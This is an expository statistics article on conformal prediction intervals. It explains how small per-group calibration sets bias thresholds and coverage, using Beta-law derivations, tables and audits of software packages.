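# Small calibration sets and biased group thresholds in conformal prediction intervals

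## Split conformal prediction and coverage by group

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting a margin of error around a model's predictions. It returns an interval for a numerical outcome and a set of labels for a classification problem. The interval or set contains the true outcome at a rate the user picks beforehand, such as 90%. The model can be a linear regression, a neural network or anything else. If the model is poor, the intervals are wide, but the rate still holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method to work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik in 1998. The original version refits the model for every candidate outcome of every new case. In 2002, Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model once and so needs much less computation. It is now the most common form,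 and everything below builds on it.

### The procedure

The starting point is a collection of labelled examples, each a pair (x, y) of features x and outcome y.

1. Divide the examples into two parts and fit the model on one of them. The other part is the calibration set. It has n examples, and they play no role in fitting.
2. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly the outcome y fits the model's prediction at x. Larger means a worse fit.
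3. Compute the score of each calibration example and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take as the threshold q the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where 1−α is the target coverage and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For a new case with features x, put into the prediction set every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

In regression, the usual score is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. The prediction set is then the interval f(x) ± q. Suppose a model predicts travel times, the calibration set holds 99 trips, and the target is 90%. Then k = 90, and if the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes, every future interval is the prediction plus or minus 12 minutes. For classification, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) starts with a score of one minus the probability that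 the model assigns to the label. The prediction set then contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 1 − q.

Many other scores are possible. A constant margin suits travel times badly if long trips are less predictable than short ones, so one can divide the error by an estimate of its typical size at x. Another option is to estimate a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome and use the signed distance from y to the band between them. This is conformalized quantile regression, and it gives intervals whose width follows the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision a user makes, because it largely determines how wide the sets are. It has no bearing on whether they cover. (Some of the literature, including Vovk's papers, uses scores that run the other way, with larger values for a better fit. The inequalities flip and nothing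 else changes.)

If the calibration set is very small, k can exceed n, and there is no score at that rank. The convention is then to set q to infinity. The prediction set then contains every possible outcome, so it always covers the true outcome but gives no information about it.

### Why the threshold covers

The argument assumes only that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from a single population and for draws without replacement from a finite list, but generally not for data that drift over time.

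Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new case, computed with its true outcome. The model was already fixed before any of these n+1 examples came into play, so the score function treats them all alike and the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Suppose that no two of them are equal. Then the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n+1 scores is equally likely to be 1, 2, …, n+1. The prediction set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Since q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when Sₙ₊₁ has rank k or lower in the combined list. Therefore

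P(the set contains the true outcome) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

For the 99 trips this is 90/100, exactly the target. In general, rounding raises coverage above the target by less than 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can raise coverage further but never lower it, and adding a little random noise to the scores breaks the ties. The formula uses n+1 because the new score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. The plain 90th percentile of the calibration scores leaves out the new score, so its coverage can fall slightly below the target.

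The proof makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the data distribution, and it holds for any n. But the coverage probability is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. A user has only one, and its realised coverage (the coverage rate over unlimited new data) may be above or below the target. The probability is also an average over every kind of new case.

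### Coverage for whom?

Statisticians call this doubly averaged rate marginal coverage, and it can be very different from the coverage for a particular patient. For example, a clinic's model might read scans and return {normal}, {cancer} or {normal, cancer}, with a coverage target of 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are under 25. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for all 900 older patients and for none of the young ones, marginal coverage is exactly 90% and the guarantee holds. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, using a doctor whose blood pressure forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25.

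Group-conditional coverage is coverage among new cases from one group, here patients under 25 or older patients, again averaged over calibration sets. A clinic that wants 90% group-conditional coverage needs the prediction sets to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients under 25 and 90% of older patients.

Label-conditional coverage is coverage by group where the true outcome determines the group. Say 50 of the 1,000 patients have cancer. A procedure that always outputs {normal} is right for 95% of patients but for none of those with cancer. Label-conditional coverage of 90% rules this out, since the sets must include "cancer" for 90% of the patients who have it. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, points out that this lets the user control the counterparts of false positive and false negative rates. It also allows different targets for different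 labels, which is useful for a spam filter, where losing a real message usually does more harm than letting spam through.

The clinic knows a patient's age when the scan arrives but not the diagnosis, and the procedure has to allow for that.

*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) argues for equal coverage even when a model is much less accurate for one group than for another. Its example is a college that predicts applicants' later grades. If 90% of the intervals in every group contain the true grade, a group that the model predicts badly gets visibly wider intervals, which show the admissions office how uncertain those predictions are. With a single margin for everyone, that group's intervals would miss more often, and nobody would notice at the time. How the office should respond is a separate policy question, but the paper suggests that wide intervals should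 at least prompt the collection of more data.

### Individuals and groups

Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every exact value of the features, such as one patient's exact age, history and scan. Vovk, building on a lemma of Lei and Wasserman, proved that if a method has this property for every possible distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every feature value that has probability zero on its own. For a continuous feature, such as an exact measurement, this means practically all values. In classification, such a method includes each label, however implausible, in the prediction set with probability at least 1−α, so with 100 labels and a 90% target, the set contains at least 90 labels on average.

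The data almost surely contain no earlier case with exactly these features, so they can't rule out that outcomes behave quite differently at this one point. A method that must guard against that possibility has to allow for any outcome, even when the data are well behaved, because a finite sample can't establish that they are. Approximate results do become possible as the sample grows if we assume smoothness, meaning that similar patients have similar outcomes.

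Requiring coverage only in groups above a minimum size does not help much if the groups can be arbitrary. Barber and colleagues study the requirement that a method reach 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to run ordinary split conformal prediction at 99.5%. Even if all the errors, 0.5% of cases, fell into a single subgroup of that size, they would make up no more than 5% of it. The intervals are very wide, however, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

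The situation is different for a finite list of groups chosen in advance. The calibration set contains repeated cases from a group such as "under 25", and those cases are a fair guide to the next one.

### Separate thresholds: the Mondrian procedure

Mondrian conformal prediction handles such groups by running the calibration step once per group. A rule g(x, y) assigns every example to one of finitely many groups. The rule may use the features (age bands), the label (normal or cancer) or both (cancer in patients under 25). Each group g has n_g calibration examples and its own threshold q_g, the score at rank ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉ among that group's scores. A candidate outcome y enters the prediction set for x if s(x, y) is at most the threshold of the group that (x, y) belongs to.

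The same proof works within each group with almost no changes. Given which of the n+1 examples fall into group g, and given that the new case is one of them, the examples in the group are still exchangeable. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n_g+1 ranks within the group, and coverage in the group is at least 1−α. The user has to choose the grouping rule beforehand or derive it from the data used for fitting, because choosing it after seeing the calibration scores would break the exchangeability that the proof requires.

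Groups can share one model and still have separate thresholds. Romano and colleagues compare a single model fitted to everybody with a model per group, and the guarantee holds for both. A shared model can use data from the large groups to improve predictions for the small ones, but each group's threshold must be calibrated on scores from that group alone.

With groups based on features the new case belongs to a known group, and the user simply looks up the threshold. With labels the group is the very thing that the user is trying to predict. The way around this is to take each candidate label in turn, suppose provisionally that it is the true one, and test it against its own threshold. Suppose the clinic's calibration set has 190 normal scans and 19 cancers. At a target of 90% the thresholds are the 172nd smallest of the normal scores and the 18th smallest of the cancer scores; say these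 are 0.30 and 0.92. The cancer threshold is high because the model often gives real cancers a low probability. Now a scan comes in to which the model assigns 88% for normal and 12% for cancer:

| Candidate label | Model's probability | Score | Threshold for that label | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.30 | yes |
| Cancer | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.92 | yes |

The set is {normal, cancer}. A pooled threshold, computed from all 209 scores together, would lie between 0.30 and 0.92, and if it were below 0.88, it would exclude the cancer label from this set. For labels, the procedure is often called classwise conformal prediction. It also works for a numerical outcome divided into ranges. Each candidate value is compared with the threshold for its range, and the resulting set can have gaps.

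### When the groups are small

All of this holds for any n_g, just as the marginal guarantee holds for any n. But n_g can be tiny even when n is large. A group needs at least 9 calibration examples for its threshold to be finite at a 90% target, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%. A label with fewer examples than the minimum enters every prediction set, whatever the scan looks like. *pintervals* (2026), a paper on software for the statistical language R, identifies having enough calibration points in each group as the limiting factor for narrow intervals.

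Groups only a little larger than the minimum are common in practice. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted answers to a five-point opinion question for 4,591 members of a US survey panel, divided into 12 groups by race and education. Averaged over 100 random splits, the groups had between 32 and 355 calibration respondents each, and three had fewer than 50. For Black college graduates, with about 45, moving from a pooled to a separate threshold raised coverage from 86.7% to 92.5%, against a target of 90%, and added 0.44 answers to the average prediction set. In the largest group, the average set shrank by 0.03 answers. Part of the 0.44 increase must be a proper correction, since the pooled threshold gave the group too little coverage, but part may come from estimating a threshold from only about 45 scores. Rafe and Das attribute the increase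 to both small groups and differences in how well the model's confidence fits each group. The reported averages do not separate the correction from the effect of small samples.

At a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score in a group of 10 calibration points, the second largest in a group of 20 and the fifth largest in a group of 50, so one or two unusual cases can move it a long way. The coverage guarantee still holds because it averages over calibration sets, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with few calibration points, a considerable share of those sets give coverage well below the guaranteed average. How do a group's coverage and interval width change when n_g is 10, 20 or 50, and can anything correct the problem without doing more harm than good?

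## How a small sample biases a group's threshold

A threshold computed from 20 scores can be biased in two ways that are easy to confuse. Coverage bias is the average coverage probability of such thresholds over calibration sets, minus the target. Threshold bias is the average threshold minus the true quantile, which is the threshold a user would pick with unlimited data from the group. It is measured in the units of the score, such as minutes of travel time. Either bias can be zero when the other is not. They can also have opposite signs, so that the threshold is too high on average but its average coverage is below the target.

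### Expected coverage at rank k

Assume a group's scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties do not occur. Let F(s) be the probability that a score from the group is at or below s. A threshold q then has realised coverage F(q).

By the probability integral transform, F(S) is uniform between 0 and 1 for a randomly drawn score S. For example, F(S) is at most 0.3 when S is among the lowest 30% of scores, which happens with probability 30%. Applying F to all n_g calibration scores therefore gives n_g independent uniform numbers in the same order. When the k-th smallest score is the threshold, the realised coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers.

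The n_g numbers cut the line from 0 to 1 into n_g + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the k-th smallest lies k gaps from 0. This agrees with the earlier ranking argument:

expected coverage at rank k = k/(n_g+1).

The transform also gives the realised coverage of each calibration set, and *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) uses it to derive the whole distribution of that coverage. Coverage bias depends only on the group's size, the rank and the target, not on the shape of the score distribution.

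### The uncorrected quantile

An obvious threshold for a 90% target is the smallest score that has at least 90% of the group's calibration scores at or below it. Its rank is ⌈n_g(1−α)⌉. The corrected rank, which split conformal prediction uses, is ⌈(n_g+1)(1−α)⌉. At α = 0.1 they compare as follows:

| n_g | Uncorrected rank | Expected coverage | Corrected rank | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
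| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.818 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 18 | 17 | 0.895 | 18 | 0.947 |
| 19 | 18 | 0.900 | 18 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.857 | 19 | 0.905 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.882 | 46 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.891 | 91 | 0.901 |

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* gives the exact coverage bias of the uncorrected rank. If n_g(1−α) is a whole number, the bias is −(1−α)/(n_g+1). Otherwise it is (α − r)/(n_g+1), where r is the fractional part of n_g(1−α). At a 90% target, r is always a multiple of 0.1, so expected coverage is exact for groups of 9, 19, 29 and so on, and too low for all other sizes. At other targets, expected coverage can occasionally be too high. For example, with 13 scores and a target of 85%, the uncorrected rank is 12 and expected coverage is 12/14, or 85.7%.

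Software often computes a slightly different quantile. By default NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, interpolates between neighbouring scores and puts the 90% quantile at position 1 + 0.9(n_g − 1) in the sorted list. With 10 scores this is position 9.1, just above the second largest. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen software packages and found that some of their conformal intervals use this quantile. Its expected coverage is about (1 + 0.9(n_g − 1))/(n_g+1), and exactly that if the scores are uniform. In simulation, its coverage was 83.0% with 9 scores, 83.3% with 10, 86.2% with 20 and 88.5% with 50. The exact 90% coverage at sizes 9 and 19 in the table therefore holds only when the threshold is at a whole-number rank.

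One of these packages, statsforecast, treats each forecast horizon (one day ahead, two days ahead and so on) as a group with its own threshold, which by default it bases on just two past errors. Its nominal 90% intervals covered 63% to 65% on 4,000 simulated series, where the formula gives 63%. Manokhin also ran the package on daily births in the United States, the flow of a Canadian river and electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. Coverage was between 61% and 66% with two errors per horizon, and between 79% and 82% with ten. These results are close to the formula, although it does not strictly apply because forecast errors are not exchangeable. Applying the corrected rank to all earlier errors raised coverage to about 91%. Much of that gain may be due to the larger number of errors, since each threshold then used far more than ten.

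### Rounding at the corrected rank

Because (n_g+1)(1−α) is rarely a whole number, rounding it up usually raises expected coverage above the target. For a group with 10 calibration points, expected coverage can only be 1/11, 2/11 and so on up to 10/11, and the lowest of these that reaches 90% is 10/11, or about 90.9%.

Round group sizes such as 10, 20 and 50 make the correction look better than it is. At a 90% target, they are the worst sizes for the uncorrected rank and among the best for the corrected one. With 18 scores, the uncorrected rank's coverage is half a percentage point below the target, while the corrected rank's is 4.7 points above it. Averaged over any ten consecutive sizes, the uncorrected rank covers too little by about 0.45/(n_g+1), and the corrected rank covers too much by the same amount. The correction's errors are therefore no smaller on average, but they never put coverage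 below the target, which is the reason to use it.

Rounding can also make coverage differ between groups for reasons unrelated to the model. If two groups have identical score distributions but one has 18 calibration examples and the other has 19, their expected coverages are 94.7% and 90%. Anyone comparing coverage across small groups should first compute k/(n_g+1) for each. Interpolating between ranks or randomising the choice of rank can remove most or all of this effect, but both methods have drawbacks.

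The exact formula in Rafe and Das gives an expected coverage of 30/33, or 90.9%, for their smallest group, which has 32 respondents. They also give 1 − α + 1/(n_g+1), or 93.0% for this group, as its "effective coverage floor", but that expression is an upper bound. The exact formula partly explains the 92.5% coverage that they found for Black college graduates. At group sizes around 45, rounding adds about one percentage point on average, so the other one and a half points above the 90% target need a different explanation, such as tied scores.

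Implementations sometimes use a score above the corrected rank. The sample code in Angelopoulos and Bates's tutorial computes the right quantile level, k/n, but passes it to NumPy with the option "higher", which returns the score at rank k+1 whenever k is less than n. This hardly matters with 500 calibration examples, but in a group of 19 the code returns the largest score, which has an expected coverage of 95%.

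### Infinite thresholds

The corrected rank exceeds n_g when (n_g+1)(1−α) > n_g, or equivalently when n_g < 1/α − 1. At a 90% target, a group therefore needs at least 9 examples to have a finite threshold. In a smaller group, even a threshold set at the largest score covers too little on average. With eight scores, it covers 8/9, or 88.9%. Since no finite threshold taken from the group's own scores can guarantee the target coverage, the threshold is set to infinity by convention.

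In classification, an infinite threshold for one rare label may be tolerable. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) warn in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* that many such labels make the prediction sets too large to be useful. Manokhin tested a routine in the TorchCP library that includes a label in every prediction set if it can't assign that label to a cluster of similar ones. With 30 rare labels out of 100, the average set held 34.3 labels, compared with 6.0 for ordinary split conformal prediction.

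A group whose expected size meets the minimum can still fall below it, because the number of its members in the calibration set is usually random. For example, a group that makes up 5% of the population has an expected size of 15 in a calibration set of 300, but about 3.4% of such sets contain eight or fewer of its members. If the outcome is unbounded, the group's interval is infinite in those cases, which makes its average width over all calibration sets infinite too. Reported average widths for small groups therefore depend on how the analyst treated infinite intervals.

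Several packages give wrong intervals for small calibration sets without a warning. When there are too few calibration errors for the target coverage, the forecasting library Darts returns the largest one, so with three errors its 90% intervals cover only 75% of cases. The library crepes, which supports Mondrian thresholds, gives a new case the interval [0, 0] if its group has no calibration examples, when the valid interval is the whole real line. It also returns an infinite interval for a group with exactly nine calibration examples at a 90% target, where a finite one is valid, because a computer can't store 0.1 exactly and the rounding error pushes the rank up by one.

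If a group has no calibration examples, any finite threshold for it must rely on information from outside the group. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), for example, predicts a class's threshold from the model's parameters, using a relationship fitted on other classes. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds for that class.

### Thresholds that are too high on average

A group's threshold can be biased even when its expected coverage is exact. Suppose the group's scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a simple model for errors that are mostly small but occasionally large. The share of scores above s is e^(−s), so the true 90% quantile is ln 10 ≈ 2.303.

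To find the expected threshold, think of the scores as the lifetimes of n_g light bulbs that someone switches on together. The first failure comes after 1/n_g on average. Exponential lifetimes have no memory, so the surviving bulbs are as good as new, and the next failure takes another 1/(n_g−1) on average. The k-th smallest score is the time of the k-th failure. Adding up the waiting times gives

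expected threshold = 1/n_g + 1/(n_g−1) + … + 1/(n_g−k+1) = H(n_g) − H(n_g−k),

where H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m is the m-th harmonic number and H(0) = 0. At the corrected rank for a 90% target:

| n_g | Rank | Expected coverage | Expected threshold | Excess over 2.303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.900 | 2.829 | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 | 2.929 | 27% |
| 19 | 18 | 0.900 | 2.548 | 11% |
| 50 | 46 | 0.902 | 2.416 | 5% |
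| 99 | 90 | 0.900 | 2.348 | 2% |

In a group of 19, the threshold is 11% too high on average even though coverage bias is zero, because of the shape of the quantile function Q. Q(u) is the score that a share u of the group's scores falls below, and the threshold is Q evaluated at the realised coverage. For exponential scores, Q(u) = −ln(1−u), which is convex and gets steeper as u approaches 1.

If one calibration set has a realised coverage of 85% and another has 95%, their average coverage matches the 90% target. Their thresholds are 1.897 and 2.996, which average 2.446, above the 2.303 that gives 90% coverage. The average is too high because covering five points too much raises the threshold by 0.693, while covering five points too little lowers it by only 0.405. By Jensen's inequality, when Q is convex, the average of Q over varying coverages is at least Q of the average coverage. The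 excess is roughly half the curvature of Q at the target times the variance of realised coverage, so it shrinks about in proportion to 1/n_g.

In the group of 10, rounding accounts for 0.095 of the total excess of 0.626. It raises expected coverage from 90% to 90.9%, where the true quantile is 2.398. Convexity accounts for the remaining 0.531, so eliminating the rounding would still leave most of the excess.

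If the score is the absolute error, the interval is 2q wide, so the percentages in the table also apply to average width. With 19 calibration examples, the group's intervals are on average 11% wider than with the true quantile, but average coverage is no higher. In conformalized quantile regression, the threshold is only a margin added to an existing band, so the relative effect on the whole interval is usually smaller.

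Scaling the threshold down until it is right on average makes expected coverage too low. In the group of 19, this means multiplying the threshold by 0.904, which lowers expected coverage from 90% to 87.7%. No rescaling can make both the average threshold and expected coverage correct as long as realised coverage varies from one calibration set to the next and Q is convex. With the uncorrected rank in a group of 18, the average threshold of 2.495 is too high even though expected coverage, at 89.5%, is too low.

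The size of the threshold bias, unlike that of the coverage bias, depends on the score distribution. For uniform scores, Q is a straight line, and the average threshold is exactly right whenever expected coverage is. Heavier tails increase the bias. If the share of scores above s is 1/s² (for s of at least 1), the true 90% quantile is 3.162, but the average threshold from 19 examples is 3.888, which is 23% too high. Q is convex wherever larger scores are rarer than smaller ones, which is typical of the upper tail of absolute errors. When the score is one minus the predicted probability, Q can instead be concave and the average threshold slightly too low. This can happen when the model gives a label almost no probability even when it is the true one, so that the label's scores cluster just below 1.

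Statisticians who study extreme events have argued about these two criteria for decades. They plot ranked observations, such as yearly floods, against estimated probabilities, and must assign a probability to the m-th smallest of n values. Makkonen, in *Bringing closure to the plotting position controversy*, argues that this probability is m/(n+1) whatever the distribution and that all other formulas should be abandoned. *Unbiased plotting positions*, a widely cited review, argues that the quantiles read off the plot should be right on average, which requires a different formula for each distribution. For prediction intervals, the guarantee concerns coverage, so m/(n+1) is the relevant quantity. Threshold bias then widens the intervals but does not weaken the guarantee.

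### Other uses of the word "bias"

Papers on conformal prediction also use "bias" for errors unrelated to rounding or a small calibration set. In *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024), the bias is the fitted model's error in estimating a quantile, which the calibration step is meant to correct. In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025), it comes from estimating the score distribution at one feature value using cases at nearby values. Quantile regression with one parameter per group can also produce intervals that cover too little, because it fits many parameters to the same scores.

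*Beyond Marginal Validity* (2026) studies thresholds that give more weight to calibration cases near the new one, and splits their coverage error into three terms. Localization bias comes from using cases that are not quite like the new one. Calibration error is the noise of a finite sample. Level shift is a deliberate upward adjustment that plays a similar role to the corrected rank. The paper also bounds coverage and interval length separately, and translating an error in probability into an error in score units affects only the bound on length.

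Authors who warn about separate thresholds for small groups often mean that the thresholds are noisy. Ding and colleagues call the thresholds of small classes "very noisy", and *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) describes them as less precise. Neither description implies that average coverage is below the target. At the corrected rank, average coverage is never below the target and exceeds it by less than 1/(n_g+1), which is 4.8 percentage points for a group of 20 and 2.0 points for a group of 50. Coverage from a single calibration set can miss the target by much more than that.

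## How widely a group's coverage varies between calibration samples

Expected coverage is an average over calibration sets, but a group's one threshold comes from a single set. The probability integral transform, which gave that average, also gives the full distribution of the threshold's coverage across calibration sets.

### The Beta law

As before, the realised coverage C at rank k is the k-th smallest of n_g independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. C is at or below a level t exactly when at least k of the n_g numbers are. Each number is at or below t with probability t, so

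P(C ≤ t) = sum over j from k to n_g of (n_g choose j) · t^j · (1−t)^(n_g−j).

Differentiating gives a density proportional to t^(k−1) · (1−t)^(n_g−k). The exponents have a simple reading: one number lies at t, k−1 lie below it and n_g−k lie above it. This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n_g+1−k:

C ~ Beta(k, n_g+1−k).

Its mean is k/(n_g+1), the expected coverage found earlier, and its variance is k(n_g+1−k)/((n_g+1)²(n_g+2)). At the corrected rank, the standard deviation is therefore about √(α(1−α)/(n_g+2)). The model and the shape of the score distribution play no part. Vovk brought the result into conformal prediction and showed how it follows from the older statistical theory of tolerance regions. For a 90% target, the exact values are:

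| n_g | Law | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 90% | Below 85% | Below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(10, 1) | 0.083 | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| 20 | Beta(19, 2) | 0.063 | 39% | 18% | 7% |
| 50 | Beta(46, 5) | 0.041 | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | Beta(91, 10) | 0.030 | 45% | 6% | 0.2% |

A group needs roughly four times as many examples to halve the spread in its coverage. A group of 100 is more likely to fall below the 90% target than a group of 10. With 10 examples, the most likely coverage values are close to 100%, but a long tail of low values pulls the mean down to 90.9%. With 100 examples, coverage stays in a narrow, nearly symmetric band around 90%, so it falls short almost half the time but seldom by much. The chance of falling below 80% or 85% is therefore a better guide to harm than the chance of missing the target.

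Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, used the distribution of realised coverage to calculate required sample sizes. With a 90% target, it takes 90 calibration examples to get realised coverage within five percentage points of the target with 90% probability, and 128 with 95% probability. Getting within one point with 95% probability takes 3,448 examples.

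General-purpose bounds are much looser than the exact Beta law at these sizes. Under the Beta law, a threshold from 20 scores covers at least 82% of new cases with 90% probability, while a simple bound in Vovk's paper guarantees only 66% with the same probability.

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues observed the same spread on real data in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They trained a classifier to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, then calibrated it repeatedly on small separate sets. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%; the Beta law gives 0.85^10, or 19.7%. With 200 images, such shortfalls almost disappeared; the Beta law gives a frequency of about 1.5%.

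### One hundred groups of ten

Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. Now divide those 1,000 examples equally among 100 groups and give each group its own threshold. Every group has 10 examples, its threshold is the largest of its 10 scores, and its realised coverage follows Beta(10, 1). For this law the sum above has a single term:

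P(C ≤ t) = t^10.

Coverage is below 90% with probability 0.9^10 = 0.349 and below 80% with probability 0.8^10 = 0.107. Of the 100 groups, about 35 are therefore expected to fall below 90%, 11 below 80% and 3 below 70%. If the groups' calibration scores are independent, the number below 90% will usually be between 25 and 45. The chance that all 100 groups reach 80% is less than one in 80,000, and the lowest coverage among them has a median of 61%.

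The guarantee still holds for every one of these groups, because each group's coverage averages at least 90% over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. A deployment uses only one of those sets, and a single set can leave 35 groups with low coverage without lowering any group's average below 90%. If the groups are equally common, overall coverage is about 90.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points across calibration sets, so a check of marginal coverage would not reveal the low coverage in those groups.

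In practice, a clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then applies the same thresholds to many patients, so a group with an unlucky threshold stays under-covered for as long as that threshold is in use. One can defend the procedure on the ground that it favours no group beforehand, since chance determines which groups are under-covered and these would change with a new calibration set. Kladny and colleagues reply that averaging over calibration sets would help patients only if the clinic recalibrated with fresh data before each round of use.

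A user can't tell from the calibration data which groups have low coverage, because each threshold covers all 10 of the scores it came from, whether the group's true coverage is high or low. Setting the threshold at a higher-ranked score makes low coverage rarer but widens the intervals. This isn't possible with a group of 10, where the threshold is already the largest score.

### Ties, dependence and groups chosen from the data

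The exact law holds only if the score distribution is continuous, the scores in calibration and in use are drawn independently from that same distribution, and the groups do not depend on the calibration scores.

Ties can only raise coverage, so they turn the table's probabilities of low coverage into upper bounds. The cost is larger prediction sets.

Independence matters more. Marques shows that exchangeability is enough for the Beta law, provided it holds for the calibration and future cases together. Repeated measurements often violate this. Ramos and colleagues analyze an extreme case where each independent unit contributes several nearly identical scores. Suppose a group's 50 calibration scans come from 10 patients, with 5 nearly identical scans each. The threshold has rank 46, which falls among the scans of the patient with the highest scores. Coverage for new patients then follows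 Beta(10, 1) instead of Beta(46, 5), so it varies as much as it would with only 10 independent scans.

The last condition fails when someone picks groups by looking at the calibration results. Suppose that the 100 groups of 10 all have the same score distribution, and that an analyst singles out the one with the narrowest intervals as a group that the model predicts well. That group has the lowest threshold of the 100, so it is the worst-served group, with a median coverage of 61%, compared with 93% for a group named in advance.

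### The coverage gap

Researchers usually summarise how far a method misses its target across groups with the coverage gap. For G groups with measured coverages ĉ₁, …, ĉ_G on test data, it is

coverage gap = (1/G) · Σ |ĉ_g − (1−α)|.

Ding and colleagues use it, expressed in percentage points, as their main measure for classes. The measure counts over-coverage and under-coverage equally and gives a rare group the same weight as a common one.

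When test sets are small, the average absolute coverage gap overstates the true gaps. Suppose that every group has a true coverage of exactly 90% and 50 test points. The number of covered points is then binomial with mean 45, and measured coverage has a standard deviation of √(0.09/50), or 4.2 points. Some groups come out above 90% and others below, but the absolute value makes both kinds of error positive, so they can't cancel. A normal approximation gives an expected gap of about 0.80 standard deviations, or 3.4 points; the exact binomial figure is 3.3. Adding more groups makes the average gap more stable but no smaller. Only more test points per group reduce it, and even with 500 it is still about 1.1 points.

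The same noise affects other summary statistics. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) reports the gap between the highest and lowest measured coverage among ten clusters of test cases. With 50 test points per cluster, that gap would average about 13 percentage points even if every cluster's true coverage were exactly on target. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) counts the classes whose measured coverage reaches the target. With 50 test points, a class whose true coverage is exactly 90% reaches a 90% target only 62% of the time.

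### Coverage on a finite test set

When a small calibration set sets the threshold and a small test set checks it, both add noise. Marques derives the combined distribution from ranks. The threshold covers the first test score with probability k/(n_g+1). Each test score then joins the ranking. If the threshold has covered j of the first i test points, it covers the next one with probability

(k+j)/(n_g+1+i).

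In a group of 10, for example, the first test point has a 10/11 chance of coverage. If the threshold covers it, the chance for the second is 11/12; if not, it is 10/12, because a miss is evidence that the threshold is low. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of m test points, and counting the sequences with j covered points, gives

P(j of m covered) = (m choose j) · [n_g! / ((k−1)! (n_g−k)!)] · [(k+j−1)! (n_g−k+m−j)! / (n_g+m)!].

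The number of covered points among m test points follows a beta-binomial distribution. This is equivalent to drawing the realised coverage from Beta(k, n_g+1−k) and then tossing m coins with that probability of heads. The standard deviation of measured coverage is the standard deviation of the Beta distribution multiplied by √((n_g+m+1)/m). With 50 test points, it is 9.2 percentage points instead of 8.3 for a group of 10, and 5.1 instead of 3.0 for a group of 100.

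*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that this extra variance biases estimates of how often calibration results in low coverage. The bias can be large. With 100 calibration points per group, true coverage is below 80% in about 0.2% of cases, but coverage measured on 50 test points per group is below 80% in 2.8%.

The beta-binomial law also gives the coverage gap to expect from separate thresholds when nothing is wrong except the small samples:

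| Calibration examples per group | Expected gap, unlimited test data | Expected gap, 50 test points per group |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

Test noise inflates small gaps more than large ones, so good and bad methods look more alike. The true gap for groups of 10 is 2.8 times that for groups of 100, but the measured gap is only 1.8 times as large. A method with a measured gap of 4 points may be nearly as good as the test can show, so readers need to know the size of the test set to interpret published gaps, including those on image datasets.

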